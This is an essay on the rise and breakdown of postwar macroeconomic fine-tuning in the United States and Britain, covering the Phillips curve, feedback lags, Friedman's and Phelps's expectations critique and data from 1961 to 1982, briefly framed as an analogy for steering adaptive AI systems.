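# The Failure of Postwar Macroeconomic Fine-Tuning and What It Implies for Steering AI

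## What fine-tuning was and how it broke down, 1961 to 1982

Macroeconomic fine-tuning was the attempt to hold unemployment and output near chosen levels by frequently adjusting taxes, government spending and interest rates in the decades after the Second World War. The American and British governments practised it most confidently in the 1960s, advised by economists who used statistical models of the economy's past behaviour. The results looked good for most of that decade, and unemployment in the United States fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Then inflation and unemployment rose together, although economists had expected inflation to fall when unemployment rose. Both were above 8 per cent by 1975. By 1980 American consumer prices were rising at 13.5 per cent a year, and fine-tuning had lost most of its authority.

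Many proposals for steering AI systems, or economies in which AI systems act, have the same outline: measure some behaviour, compare it with what one wants, adjust something, repeat. An economy is an adaptive system, meaning that its parts (workers, firms, lenders) change their behaviour in response to how governments steer them, and an AI system under training or oversight may be one too. How far the likeness goes depends on what went wrong in the economic case, and economists still argue about that. (Machine-learning engineers use "fine-tuning" for something unrelated, the further training of an existing model. The economists' sense is decades older.)

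### Steering by feedback

Feedback control means measuring how far a system is from its target and adjusting a setting to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. A government that manages employment this way has a target, such as an unemployment rate of 4 per cent. It directly sets an instrument, such as a tax rate, and measures unemployment, in the American case through a monthly survey of households. Statisticians need weeks to produce the figures, legislators may need a year or more to change a tax, and households and firms then take months to change their spending. The correction therefore always responds to a past state of the economy.

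Some postwar economists took this picture from engineering literally. In the summer of 1949, A. W. Phillips, a New Zealander who had trained as an electrical engineer before studying sociology at the London School of Economics (LSE), and his economist friend Walter Newlyn built a working model of a national economy from transparent plastic pipes and tanks. In the machine, described in *The Moniac* (Bissell, 2007), coloured water entered at the top as national income. Some flowed off as taxes and savings, and the rest continued as consumption. Other pipes carried imports and exports, and the levels in the tanks represented financial balances. Floats and pulleys opened and closed the valves so that a change in one flow affected the others, and part of the mechanism simulated a government adjusting its budget in response. Pens plotted the results on paper, covering several years of boom and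 slump in a few minutes.

Phillips demonstrated the machine to an audience of economists at the LSE in November 1949. It was accurate to within about 4 per cent, which was too imprecise for forecasting, and its users valued it mainly for teaching, though one of the dozen or so copies went to the central bank of Guatemala. In a 1954 article based on his doctoral thesis, Phillips used the terms engineers apply to industrial controllers to set out what a government should respond to when stabilising the economy: the size of the present error (proportional control), the error accumulated over time (integral control) and the speed at which the error is changing (derivative control). He already saw that a government that combined these responses badly could make the economy swing more.

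The vocabulary of targets and instruments came from Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist with a doctorate in physics who ran the Netherlands' Central Planning Bureau after the war. He showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets, because each target is an equation to satisfy and each instrument is an unknown the government can choose to satisfy it. If total spending in the economy is its only instrument, a government cannot choose unemployment and inflation separately, because choosing one determines the other.

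Economists used statistics to estimate how much inflation came with a given level of unemployment. Tinbergen had built the first statistical model of a whole economy in 1936, and by the 1960s mainframe computers had made large ones practical. These econometric models were sets of equations whose coefficients economists estimated from past data. According to Gordon's *The History of the Phillips Curve*, they generally handled inflation in two steps. One equation predicted wage growth, mainly from unemployment and a measure of expected inflation based on past inflation. Another calculated prices from wages by allowing for the growth of productivity (output per hour of work) and adding a profit margin. An adviser could enter a tax cut into the model and get a forecast path for jobs and prices. These forecasts depended on the coefficients staying the same as they had been in the past.

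### Phillips's curve and the American menu

The wage equation in those models descended from a paper on British history. Phillips wanted to know whether wages behave like other prices, rising fast when buyers compete for something scarce. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, took an index of British hourly wages and the unemployment percentages that trade unions had reported, and plotted one against the other for each year from 1861 to 1913. Wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising, at the same level of unemployment. To cancel this out he sorted the years into six bands of unemployment, averaged each band and fitted a curve to the six averages:

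*y* + 0.900 = 9.638 · *x*^(−1.394)

where *y* is the annual percentage change in wages and *x* the unemployment percentage. The curve is steep at one end and almost flat at the other. Cutting unemployment from 2 per cent to 1 per cent takes wage growth from about 2.8 to about 8.7 per cent a year. Letting it rise from 5.5 to 10 per cent lowers wage growth only from zero to about minus one half, which fitted Phillips's suspicion that workers resist wage cuts even when jobs are scarce.

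Phillips's curve, fitted to data that ended in 1913, also closely matched some later years. From 1925 to 1929, with the government squeezing the economy to restore the pound's prewar value in gold, British unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, compared with the 0.56 per cent fall the curve gives. For 1955, with a seven-month lag, the curve gives a wage rise of 6.8 per cent, and the actual rise was 6.9. The years 1951 and 1952 did not fit. Import prices had leapt after the devaluation of the pound and the outbreak of the Korean War, and in 1951 wages rose by 10.5 per cent where the curve gives 5.2. Phillips made such years an explicit exception and thought them very rare except as a result of war.

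Phillips estimated from the fitted curve that, if productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, prices would hold steady at a little under 2½ per cent unemployment, and wages at about 5½ per cent. He called his conclusions tentative. The relation soon became known as the Phillips curve, and most economists came to draw it with price inflation instead of wage growth on the vertical axis.

Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, brought the idea from Britain to the United States. They plotted American wage growth against unemployment and admitted that at first sight there were "points all over the place". Leaving aside the 1930s and the early years of the First World War, they found that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was lower. They also found that the relationship had shifted upward in the 1940s and 1950s, so that the same unemployment now came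 with faster wage growth. They then drew a curve for prices and described it as a "menu of choice". Stable prices would come with unemployment of about 5½ per cent, while unemployment of 3 per cent would come with prices rising by about 4½ per cent a year. They presented these numbers as guesses for the next few years and warned that policy might shift the curve up or down in the longer run.

Samuelson and Solow relied a good deal on the eye in drawing their famous curve. DeLong (1997), in *America's Peacetime Inflation*, regressed wage growth on unemployment for the twenty-five years before 1960 and found no slope. One can get a curve like theirs by dropping the Depression and the years of wartime price controls and adding the 1920s, but DeLong remarks that one has to work at it. He was more troubled by their description of 3 per cent unemployment as a goal for the "nonperfectionist". Except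 in wartime, American unemployment had not been that low since the Depression.

### Heller, the gap and the word

In January 1961 Walter Heller, an economist from the University of Minnesota, became chairman of President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, the small group Congress created in 1946 to advise the White House. He served under Kennedy and then Johnson until November 1964, and Gardner Ackley and then Arthur Okun succeeded him. *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, a history of the period, describes these three chairmen as the true creators of what people called the "new economics".

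Its central measurement was the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, which is what it could produce without raising inflation. In practice the Council took potential output to be what the country would produce with 4 per cent unemployment. Okun's rule for calculating it was that for every percentage point of unemployment above 4, potential output was about 3.2 per cent higher than actual output. In 1961 unemployment was 2.7 points above 4 per cent, which makes the gap about 8.6 per cent, or some $45 billion in an economy producing a little over $500 billion a year. The Council estimated the gap at $40 billion in its 1962 report, a figure the Tax Foundation, a tax research group, thought perhaps generous. Heller later spoke of $50 billion for 1960 and 1961.

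Nobody can observe potential output, though, and the estimated gap depends heavily on Okun's choice of 4 per cent unemployment as full employment. Using present-day estimates, Gordon puts the unemployment rate at which American inflation would have held steady in 1963 at 5.5 to 6 per cent. Replacing 4 with 5.5 in Okun's rule cuts the 1961 gap by more than half, to under 4 per cent.

The gap also changed what policymakers tried to correct. In the 1950s governments had mostly acted against recessions. Heller told an audience at Harvard in March 1966 that policy had left this habit behind and now centred on closing the gap, so an economy growing below its potential still called for stimulus. In that lecture, *Advice and Consensus in Economic Policy Making*, he described economists as people who think in tradeoffs, and the first he listed was between jobs and inflation, for which they had the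 Phillips curve. His Council had also looked for other instruments. It supported an attempt to lower long-term interest rates, to encourage investment at home, while raising short-term rates, to keep money from flowing abroad. It also set up the first voluntary guidelines to restrain wages and prices directly, though according to the short biography at Econlib, these were enforced by veiled threats.

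Francis Bator, who advised Johnson in the White House, credits Heller with the phrase "fine tuning" in his entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. Heller's meaning is clear from *New Dimensions of Political Economy* (1966), a book based on his lectures, where he asked for taxes and interest rates that move "up as inflation pressures mount and down as demand ebbs". This is a symmetrical feedback rule. Heller knew the symmetry was the hard part, and warned that if governments fought slumps harder than booms, the resulting inflation could discredit the approach.

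Confidence was high by the end of 1965, when the TIME article *We Are All Keynesians Now* described a government that could bring about "calculated prosperity" through tax, credit and budget policy. (John Maynard Keynes, a British economist, had argued in the 1930s that economies do not return to full employment unaided.) Arthur Burns, an expert on business cycles who had held Heller's post under President Eisenhower, was less confident. In his 1967 review of Heller's book, *Heller's "New Dimensions of Political Economy"* (Burns 1969), he doubted that forecasts were accurate enough for "fine fiscal tuning". He also argued that if governments raised and lowered income taxes at short intervals, people would come to expect it, and might hardly alter their spending in response to a tax change they believed to be temporary.

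### The record in the United States

The figures below are annual averages. The unemployment rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012). The inflation rates are yearly changes in consumer prices, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis tabulates from BLS data in *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Circumstances |
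|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.1 | Kennedy takes office |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 | second stage of the tax cut |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 2.8 | Vietnam spending rising |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | temporary surtax in force |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.3 | wage and price freeze |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 | recession after the first oil shock |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 | second oil shock |
| 1982 | 9.7 | 6.1 | recession under tight money |

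Through 1969 the rows follow a curve much like the one Samuelson and Solow drew, and the last of them lies a little beyond their point B, with somewhat more of both unemployment and inflation. After that the rows no longer follow a curve. Unemployment averaged 5.5 per cent in 1962 and 5.6 per cent in both 1972 and 1974, but inflation rose from 1.2 per cent in 1962 to 3.3 per cent in 1972 and 11.1 per cent in 1974.

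The great success of the early period was the tax cut of 1964. Kennedy proposed it in January 1963, and it was novel because the economy was already growing and the federal budget was in deficit. Congress passed it after his death, and Johnson signed it in February 1964, thirteen months after the proposal. The cut took effect in stages in 1964 and 1965 and lowered the top rate of income tax from 91 to 70 per cent. Unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 4.5 per cent in 1965 and 3.8 per cent in 1966. Consumer price inflation stayed below 2 per cent until 1966, when it reached 3 per cent. Burns pointed out that wholesale prices had risen by 4 per cent between mid-1964 and the end of 1965, and that the Vietnam War had little financial effect for most of that time. Gordon adds that unemployment had already fallen to 5.5 per cent by late 1963, the level at which Samuelson and Solow had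 estimated that prices would be stable.

The rule now called for higher taxes. In his second Harvard lecture, in March 1966, Heller urged Johnson to act quickly on a temporary tax increase, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Heller Recommends Income Tax Hike*. Johnson asked Congress for one in January 1967 and got it in June 1968, more than two years after Heller's advice. The law put a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on the income-tax bills of individuals and companies. Some officials feared that it would slow the economy too sharply, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its discount rate (the rate at which it lends to banks) in August. The slowdown did not come. Households kept spending and saved less, unemployment edged down to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and inflation rose from 4.3 per cent in 1968 to 5.5 per cent in 1969. The weak response fits what Burns had written about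 temporary taxes, but the episode is not a clean test because the Federal Reserve was easing credit for part of the time.

By then the term "fine-tuning" was under attack. In November 1968 Heller debated Milton Friedman, a University of Chicago economist and the leading critic of activist policy, in New York. The published exchange, Heller and Friedman (1969), contains one lecture on whether monetary policy was being oversold and another on whether fiscal policy was. Friedman thought both were oversold, and fine-tuning most of all.

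President Nixon took office in January 1969 and tried to bring inflation down gradually. A mild recession began at the end of that year. Unemployment rose to 4.9 per cent in 1970 and 5.9 per cent in 1971. Inflation should have fallen back towards 1 per cent according to the Phillips curve, but it was 5.8 per cent in 1970 and 4.3 per cent in 1971. On 15 August 1971 Nixon announced a ninety-day freeze on wages and prices and the end of the dollar's convertibility into gold. Economists had mostly opposed such controls. In his first Harvard lecture, Heller had cited a Gallup poll in which the public favoured a wage and price freeze for the duration of the Vietnam War by 45 per cent to 43, and guessed that nine in ten economists would call it a bad idea at that stage. Official limits on wage and price increases followed the freeze, and inflation fell to 3.3 per cent in 1972. The administration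 loosened the limits in January 1973, imposed a second freeze that June as prices jumped, and let the controls lapse in April 1974. As early as March 1972, the *American Economic Review* carried a panel on whether fiscal and monetary policy had failed, a question that Okun (1972), in *Have Fiscal and/or Monetary Policies Failed?*, called provocative and loaded.

In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. By January 1974 crude oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. This was the kind of import-price shock that Phillips had set aside as a rare exception, and it was larger than any in his postwar data. American inflation reached 11.1 per cent in 1974, while output was falling. President Ford, who had replaced Nixon that August, treated inflation as the main danger and in October asked for a one-year tax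 surcharge of 5 per cent on companies and better-off households. Three months later, with unemployment climbing fast, he asked for a tax cut instead. Congress passed one in March 1975, the month the recession ended. Unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent in 1975, the highest yet in the BLS series, which begins in 1948, and inflation averaged 9.1 per cent. Journalists and economists began to use the word stagflation for the combination of high inflation with high unemployment or weak growth.

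Unemployment then fell each year, to 5.8 per cent in 1979. Inflation eased to 5.7 per cent in 1976 and then rose every year. In 1978 Congress wrote into law targets of 4 per cent unemployment and 3 per cent inflation within five years. The figures for 1983 were 9.6 and 3.2 per cent. The revolution in Iran disrupted oil supplies from late 1978, crude prices more than doubled over the next year and a half, and inflation reached 11.3 per cent in 1979 and 13.5 per cent in 1980.

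On 6 October 1979, Paul Volcker, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for two months, announced that it would stop holding the overnight interest rate between banks close to a chosen level. It would instead target the quantity of reserves in the banking system, to limit the growth of money, and let the interest rate move freely. The Federal Reserve had changed the instrument in the feedback loop and stopped trying, for the time being, to steady unemployment. The overnight rate went above 19 per cent in 1981. A short recession in 1980 was followed by a brief recovery and then a much deeper recession from July 1981 to November 1982. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest monthly rate since the 1930s. Inflation fell to 6.1 per cent that year and 3.2 per cent in 1983, and whether it could have fallen with fewer job losses is still in dispute.

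DeLong examined a century of American prices and found that the 1970s saw the country's only peacetime outburst of inflation. Relative to its usual upward drift, the price level rose as much as it had in either world war.

### Britain

British governments could act faster than American presidents, because a chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) with a majority in Parliament can usually count on passing a budget. From 1961 the Treasury could also raise or lower taxes on goods by up to a tenth between budgets. Britain's record was much the same as America's, with bigger swings. In January 1972 unemployment passed one million, then a shocking figure. In his March budget the chancellor, Anthony Barber, cut taxes by about £1.2 billion and aimed for growth of 5 per cent a year. In November the government froze pay and prices by law. Output grew by more than 6 per cent in 1973, but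 the oil shock came late that year, and in 1975 retail prices rose by 24 per cent while output fell.

On 28 September 1976 the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that Britain used to think "you could spend your way out of a recession" by cutting taxes and raising government spending, and that this option no longer existed. To the extent it ever had, he said, it had worked by adding more inflation each time, followed by higher unemployment. The next day his chancellor, Denis Healey, announced that Britain would apply to the International Monetary Fund for a $3.9 billion loan.

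## Theory: why feedback can destabilise even a system that does not adapt

Callaghan blamed the policy's failure on inflation that grew with each round of spending, but a government's steering can do harm even in an economy where households and firms respond in the same fixed way to every tax cut. No real economy is like that, but if we assume one is, any failure that still occurs must come from the timing and strength of the policy, or from the government's ignorance of what its instruments do. Workers and firms who anticipate policy cause separate problems.

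### Delay and gain

Let *x* be the gap between unemployment and its target, in percentage points. Each period the government tries to remove a share *k* of the gap, and engineers call this share the gain. If the statistics, the legislation and the public's response together take *d* periods, then today's correction answers a gap that is *d* periods old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−*d*)

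The gap dies away only if *k* is above zero and below 2·cos(*dπ*/(2*d*+1)), a condition that Simon Levin and Robert May published in 1976 in work on animal populations. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period, about 0.62 with two and 0.24 with six. At the upper limit, the gap swings for ever without growing or shrinking. With a delay of one period and *k* equal to 1, for example, it runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats.

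Suppose a period is half a year, unemployment jumps from its target of 4 per cent to 5 per cent, and the government corrects 80 per cent of the gap it measures. The table shows the unemployment rate that follows.

| Half-years after the jump | No delay | Delay of one period | Delay of two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
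| 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

The same policy closes the gap within a year in the first column, but in the last column it produces a gap larger than the original shock. With a delay of two periods, the government orders three corrections of 0.8 points before the first one takes effect, a total of 2.4 points of stimulus for a one-point gap. A government that corrects only 14 per cent of the gap each time never overshoots, but about a sixth of the gap remains after five years.

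The government can avoid swings by subtracting the corrections already on their way before it orders another. It then orders one full correction and waits, and the gap closes in the third period. This works only if the government knows the delay. If it believes the delay is two periods when it is actually four, it orders the correction a second time. Unemployment then falls a point below target by the eighth period, and by the sixteenth the gap is twice its original size.

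### Phillips on stabilisation

Phillips had worked on this problem before he drew his curve. Time played little part in Tinbergen's theory of policy. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), Phillips objected that this kind of analysis compares an economy's starting point with its final equilibrium and leaves out the path between them. A policy that looked satisfactory at the end point could still cause fluctuations on the way, or even make a stable economy unstable. His basic model had only two relations, with production following demand after a lag and demand depending on income. To these he added a government that applied proportional, integral and derivative correction. According to Bennett's *Development of the PID Controller* (1993), manufacturers had sold controllers combining all three since 1939.

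Proportional correction cannot fully offset a lasting disturbance, because it acts only while there is a gap. If a steady drag adds 0.2 points to unemployment every period and the gain is 0.8, the gap settles at 0.25 points, where the correction cancels the drag. Integral correction keeps building until the gap closes, but it tends to overshoot because the accumulated total is still large at that point. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car's cruise control that falls short of 60 on the way up a hill and makes up for it by doing 80 on the way down. Derivative correction damps these swings by opposing rapid change.

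In 1954 Phillips assumed that responses are strongest at the start and then tail off, which is easy to handle mathematically, but real responses often build up slowly. Phillips (1957), in *Stabilisation Policy and the Time-Forms of Lagged Responses*, tried more realistic shapes on electronic simulators and used Harry Nyquist's graphical test from engineering. Roughly, the test traces a regular swing around the loop of measurement, correction and response. If the correction comes back half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the swing, and if it is also at least as large as the swing, the swing does not die out. Phillips concluded that stabilisation was more complex than his earlier paper had made it appear.

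Phillips explained the practical implications to a general audience in his 1961 inaugural lecture at the LSE. As Laidler paraphrases it in *Phillips in Retrospect*, even small errors in matching a policy's timing to the economy could turn success into damaging failure. The safest instrument was one that a government could apply quickly and that took effect quickly, and the most dangerous was one whose large effects came only after a long delay. Phillips suggested a general sales tax, adjusted often and by small amounts. He thought activist monetary policy needed far more quantitative knowledge than anyone had.

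By this standard the American income tax was a poor instrument, as the long wait for Johnson's surcharge showed. The British Treasury could vary taxes on goods between budgets, which was close to what Phillips recommended, yet Britain's swings were larger than America's. Slow legislation can therefore explain only part of what went wrong.

### Friedman's condition

Milton Friedman approached the question without assuming any particular lag or rule. His essay *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* first appeared in 1951 and is best known from his *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). Call *X* the income a country would have had without the policy, and *Z* the amount the policy adds or takes away in each period. Actual income is *X* + *Z*, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is

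Var(*X*+*Z*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*) + 2·*r*·sd(*X*)·sd(*Z*)

where sd is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Z*. The policy steadies income only if the last two terms add up to less than zero. Dividing them by sd(*Z*) gives the condition

*r* < − sd(*Z*) / (2·sd(*X*))

If the policy's effects are half as large as the fluctuations it is meant to offset, the correlation must be below −0.25 for the policy to reduce variance, and if they are equally large, it must be below −0.5. A full-sized policy with a correlation of −0.4 pushes in the right direction more often than not, but it still raises the variance by 20 per cent. For a given correlation, the best size is −*r* times the size of the fluctuations. A government that can achieve a correlation of only −0.5 should therefore aim to offset half of each swing, which would cut the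 variance by at most 25 per cent.

The condition also shows how late a policy can be before it does harm. If income follows a regular four-year cycle and the policy produces its exact mirror image, but late, the correlation reaches −0.5 when the delay is eight months, a sixth of the cycle. With a longer delay, the policy does more harm than good, and a delay of two years doubles the swing in income. Actual business cycles are irregular, which makes good timing even harder.

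The essay's algebra shows how accurate a policy must be to reduce instability, but whether governments achieve that accuracy is an empirical question. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, therefore overstates the result when it credits the essay with showing that activist policies were likely to increase instability. Friedman doubted that governments were accurate enough, because he thought the lags of monetary policy were long and variable, and he came to favour a law making the quantity of money grow at a constant rate.

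*Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972) tests this proposal in a simple model. A fixed share of each period's output gap carries over to the next, a random shock arrives each period, and policy changes take effect gradually over many periods. The government responds to the latest gap and to how much the gap has just changed. If the government knows the lags exactly, longer lags do not make output more variable, because stronger corrections can cancel their effect. The variance of output then falls to that of the shocks. With constant money growth, it is a third higher than the variance of the shocks if half of each gap carries over, and nearly three times as high if four fifths does.

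When the lags vary at random, the best policy relies less on the latest change in output, because the change becomes an even less reliable guide than the level. Weak corrections are still better than none, however long or variable the lags, as long as gaps tend to persist. Friedman's inequality shows why, since a policy with very small effects needs only a slightly negative correlation to help. But corrections that are too strong make the model economy completely unstable. Cooper and Fischer concluded that constant growth was never the best policy in their models.

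That result depends on their assumptions that the economy returns to its target unaided and that the lags follow a fixed average pattern, which the government knows. Phillips and Friedman agreed about the dangers of delay but differed over how stable a market economy is without intervention. *Debate on finetuning the basic issues*, a British survey from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, also treats this as the essential point in dispute. When private spending is steady, activism gains little and a modest error can wipe out that gain, but when spending is volatile, doing nothing also does harm.

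### Uncertainty about the instrument

William Brainard, an economist at Yale, asked in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) what a government should do when it does not know how strongly its instrument works. Suppose it wants to close a gap *g* by moving an instrument by *u*, and each unit has an effect with mean *a* and variance *s*. The expected squared gap that remains is

(*g* − *au*)² + *su*²

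Its first term falls as the government comes closer to closing the gap on average. The second grows with the size of the intervention, because a larger intervention has a less predictable effect. The total is smallest when *u* = *ag*/(*a*² + *s*), which on average closes a share *a*²/(*a*² + *s*) of the gap. With *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.25, that share is 80 per cent. For a gap of one point, the expected squared error is then 0.20, compared with 0.25 if the government tries to close the whole gap.

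Uncertainty is a reason for restraint only if larger policy changes increase it. Random shocks to the economy add the same amount to the expected error whatever the government does, so its best correction is the one it would choose if it were certain there would be no shocks.

Brainard also qualified Tinbergen's rule of one instrument per target. When effects are uncertain, a second instrument is worth using even for a single target. Two instruments like the one above, with independent effects, should each be set to close four ninths of the gap on average. The expected squared error falls from 0.20 with one instrument to 0.11 with both, because errors in one partly cancel errors in the other.

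Whether uncertainty calls for caution, the lesson many people took from Brainard, depends on what is uncertain. Ulf Söderström showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do better to respond more strongly. In a simplified case, a central bank can cut inflation only once, now, and the loss from reduced output is 5 times the square of the cut. The remaining inflation then fades by itself, keeping on average 90 per cent of its level each period. If the 90 per cent is certain, the bank should remove 51 per cent of the excess inflation. If the share instead varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 points, it should remove 67 per cent, because the uncertainty about any inflation left in place compounds over time.

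Neither result helps a government that does not know how uncertain it is. Brainard's formula assumes that *s* is known and that the gap is measured correctly. But *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) argues that strong responses to mismeasured output gaps were destabilising.

### Optimal control in the 1970s

By the early 1970s computers were fast enough for economists to look for the best policy by calculation. Cooper and Fischer had presented their work at an American conference on control theory and economic systems, and Gregory Chow and Robert Pindyck wrote books on the method. It starts with an econometric model and a loss function, a formula that adds up the squared distances of unemployment, inflation and other targets from their desired values, weighted by importance. The formula usually also penalises sharp changes in taxes or interest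 rates. The computer then works backwards, finding the best action for every possible state of the economy in the final period, then in the period before that, and so on to the present. If the model is linear, the result is a feedback rule whose gains already account for every lag in the model.

The British government appointed a Committee on Policy Optimisation, chaired by the economist James Ball, to consider how far the techniques had developed and whether it was feasible and worthwhile for the Treasury to use them. Its 1978 report favoured developing them as an aid to the Treasury's analysis. It did not propose handing decisions to a computer, since the results could be no better than the model and the weights behind them.

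Control also makes the model harder to check, as Phillips showed in a last, unfinished paper in 1968. In an economy where half of each period's gap carries over to the next, successive gaps have a correlation of 0.5 if the government does nothing. If the government learns this and exactly cancels the carry-over each period, only random shocks remain and the correlation drops to zero. The policy also has no correlation with the gap that follows it, so a statistician could easily conclude that the policy does nothing. Yet nobody in this economy has changed their behaviour, and the old pattern would return if the government stopped. The statistician also cannot separate the effect of the policy from the carry-over, because the policy is always an exact multiple of the last gap. Phillips concluded, in a passage Laidler quotes, that data from a period of control "cannot be used to obtain improved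 estimates of parameters". Laidler thinks this badly damaged Phillips's programme, because Phillips had hoped to keep re-estimating the model while using it to steer.

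## Theory: how expectations move the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment

In his last paper, Phillips modeled households and firms that kept the same habits however the government steered the economy. In the same years, Friedman and Edmund Phelps, another American economist, separately worked out what happens if those habits change with policy. Workers and firms care about what a wage will buy, so they build any inflation they expect into the wage. The Phillips curve then moves up as people come to expect inflation, and a government can lower unemployment only with inflation that people did not expect.

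### Money wages and real wages

In his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967, published as *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968), Friedman objected that Phillips had ignored the difference between money wages and real wages, meaning wages measured by what they buy. Phillips's curve fitted a world in which everybody expected stable prices, whatever happened to actual prices. A few years earlier, Brazilians had expected prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year, so wages there had to rise as fast just to keep their buying power. When Brazil cut inflation to about 45 per cent, unemployment jumped because wages were still rising in line with the old expectation.

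Friedman then asked what would happen if a central bank aimed for 3 per cent unemployment when the natural rate was higher. He defined the natural rate as the unemployment rate at which real wages grow no faster than the economy can sustain. He thought that minimum wages and strong unions raised this rate and that better information about job vacancies would lower it.

After a period of stable prices, the central bank speeds up money growth. Spending rises, and firms' selling prices respond faster than wages do. If wages rise by 2 per cent and prices by 4, employers pay 2 per cent less in real terms and hire more people. Workers who still expect stable prices see a real rise of 2 per cent and take the jobs. Before long they notice the higher prices and ask for more, so real wages recover and unemployment climbs back, although money is still growing at the faster rate. To get unemployment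 back to 3 per cent, the bank has to speed up money growth again. Friedman said, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not."

Friedman's personal judgement was a guess that the first effects of unexpectedly higher inflation would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. If he was right, a government could easily win an election or two before it faced the consequences of the inflation.

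Phelps wrote his version in the spring of 1966 at the LSE, Phillips's own university. *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* (Phelps, 1967) assumes that each extra point of expected inflation raises actual inflation by one point at any given level of employment, and that expectations gradually follow experience. In his model, policymakers choose the best point on the current Phillips curve. As people come to expect the resulting inflation, the curve rises by the full increase in their expectations. The policymakers then choose again, probably accepting somewhat more unemployment and inflation each time. They end up back at the natural rate of unemployment, with far more inflation than they intended.

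The background paper to Phelps's 2006 Nobel Prize explains that forecasts matter so much because firms adjust wages and prices only occasionally, so they have to look ahead when they do. In a second paper, published in 1968, Phelps explained wage growth without assuming that workers misjudge prices. When workers are scarce, each firm tries to pay a little more than the others to keep its staff. They cannot all pay more than the average, so wages rise faster than anyone expected.

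Phelps still saw a role for governments in managing demand. A government could gain extra jobs now by accepting permanently higher inflation later, and how far it should go depended on how heavily it discounted the future. If it did not discount the future at all, it should accept extra unemployment for a while, if necessary, to bring expected inflation down to the best level.

### A worked example

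Let *π* be inflation, *πe* expected inflation and *u* the unemployment rate, all in per cent, and suppose that

*π* = *πe* − 0.5 · (*u* − 6)

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 per cent and people expect this year's inflation to equal last year's, the simplest form of adaptive expectations. If the government holds unemployment at 4 per cent, inflation is one point higher than people expected each year, so it rises by one point a year.

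Five years at 4 per cent unemployment raise inflation by five points. They also reduce unemployment by ten point-years, a point-year being one percentage point of unemployment for one year. Returning to the old inflation rate takes ten point-years of unemployment above 6 per cent, whether the government chooses five years at 8 per cent or ten years at 7. If the curve flattens at high unemployment, as Phillips's did, the return takes more point-years than the government gained.

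In the table below, unemployment first fluctuates, then the government holds it at 4 per cent for five years and spends the next five bringing inflation down. The last column gives the forecasts of a statistician who fitted a curve to the data from the first four years.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Forecast from the curve of years 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
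| 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first four years trace a curve much like the one Phillips drew, steep at low unemployment and flat at high unemployment. The curve suggests that 4 per cent unemployment would come with 1 per cent inflation, and in year 5 it does. The correlation between unemployment and inflation is −0.95 over the first four years but only −0.29 over all fourteen, even though the same equation governs the economy throughout. A plot of the yearly change in inflation against unemployment would show every year on one straight line.

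Friedman and Phelps both used this point to explain why earlier researchers had found stable curves. Friedman thought a curve would look stable in any period when average inflation, and so expected inflation, changed little. Phelps suspected that the published estimates averaged several curves that lay close together because expected inflation had changed little.

The numbers in the equation are only illustrative, but they come close to the American record of the late 1960s. From 1966 to 1969 unemployment stayed a little below 4 per cent. At that level the equation has inflation rising by just over a point a year, and it actually rose by just under a point a year. The equation fails badly in 1974. Inflation had risen nearly eight points since 1972, and the equation accounts for less than one of them because it has no term for the price of oil.

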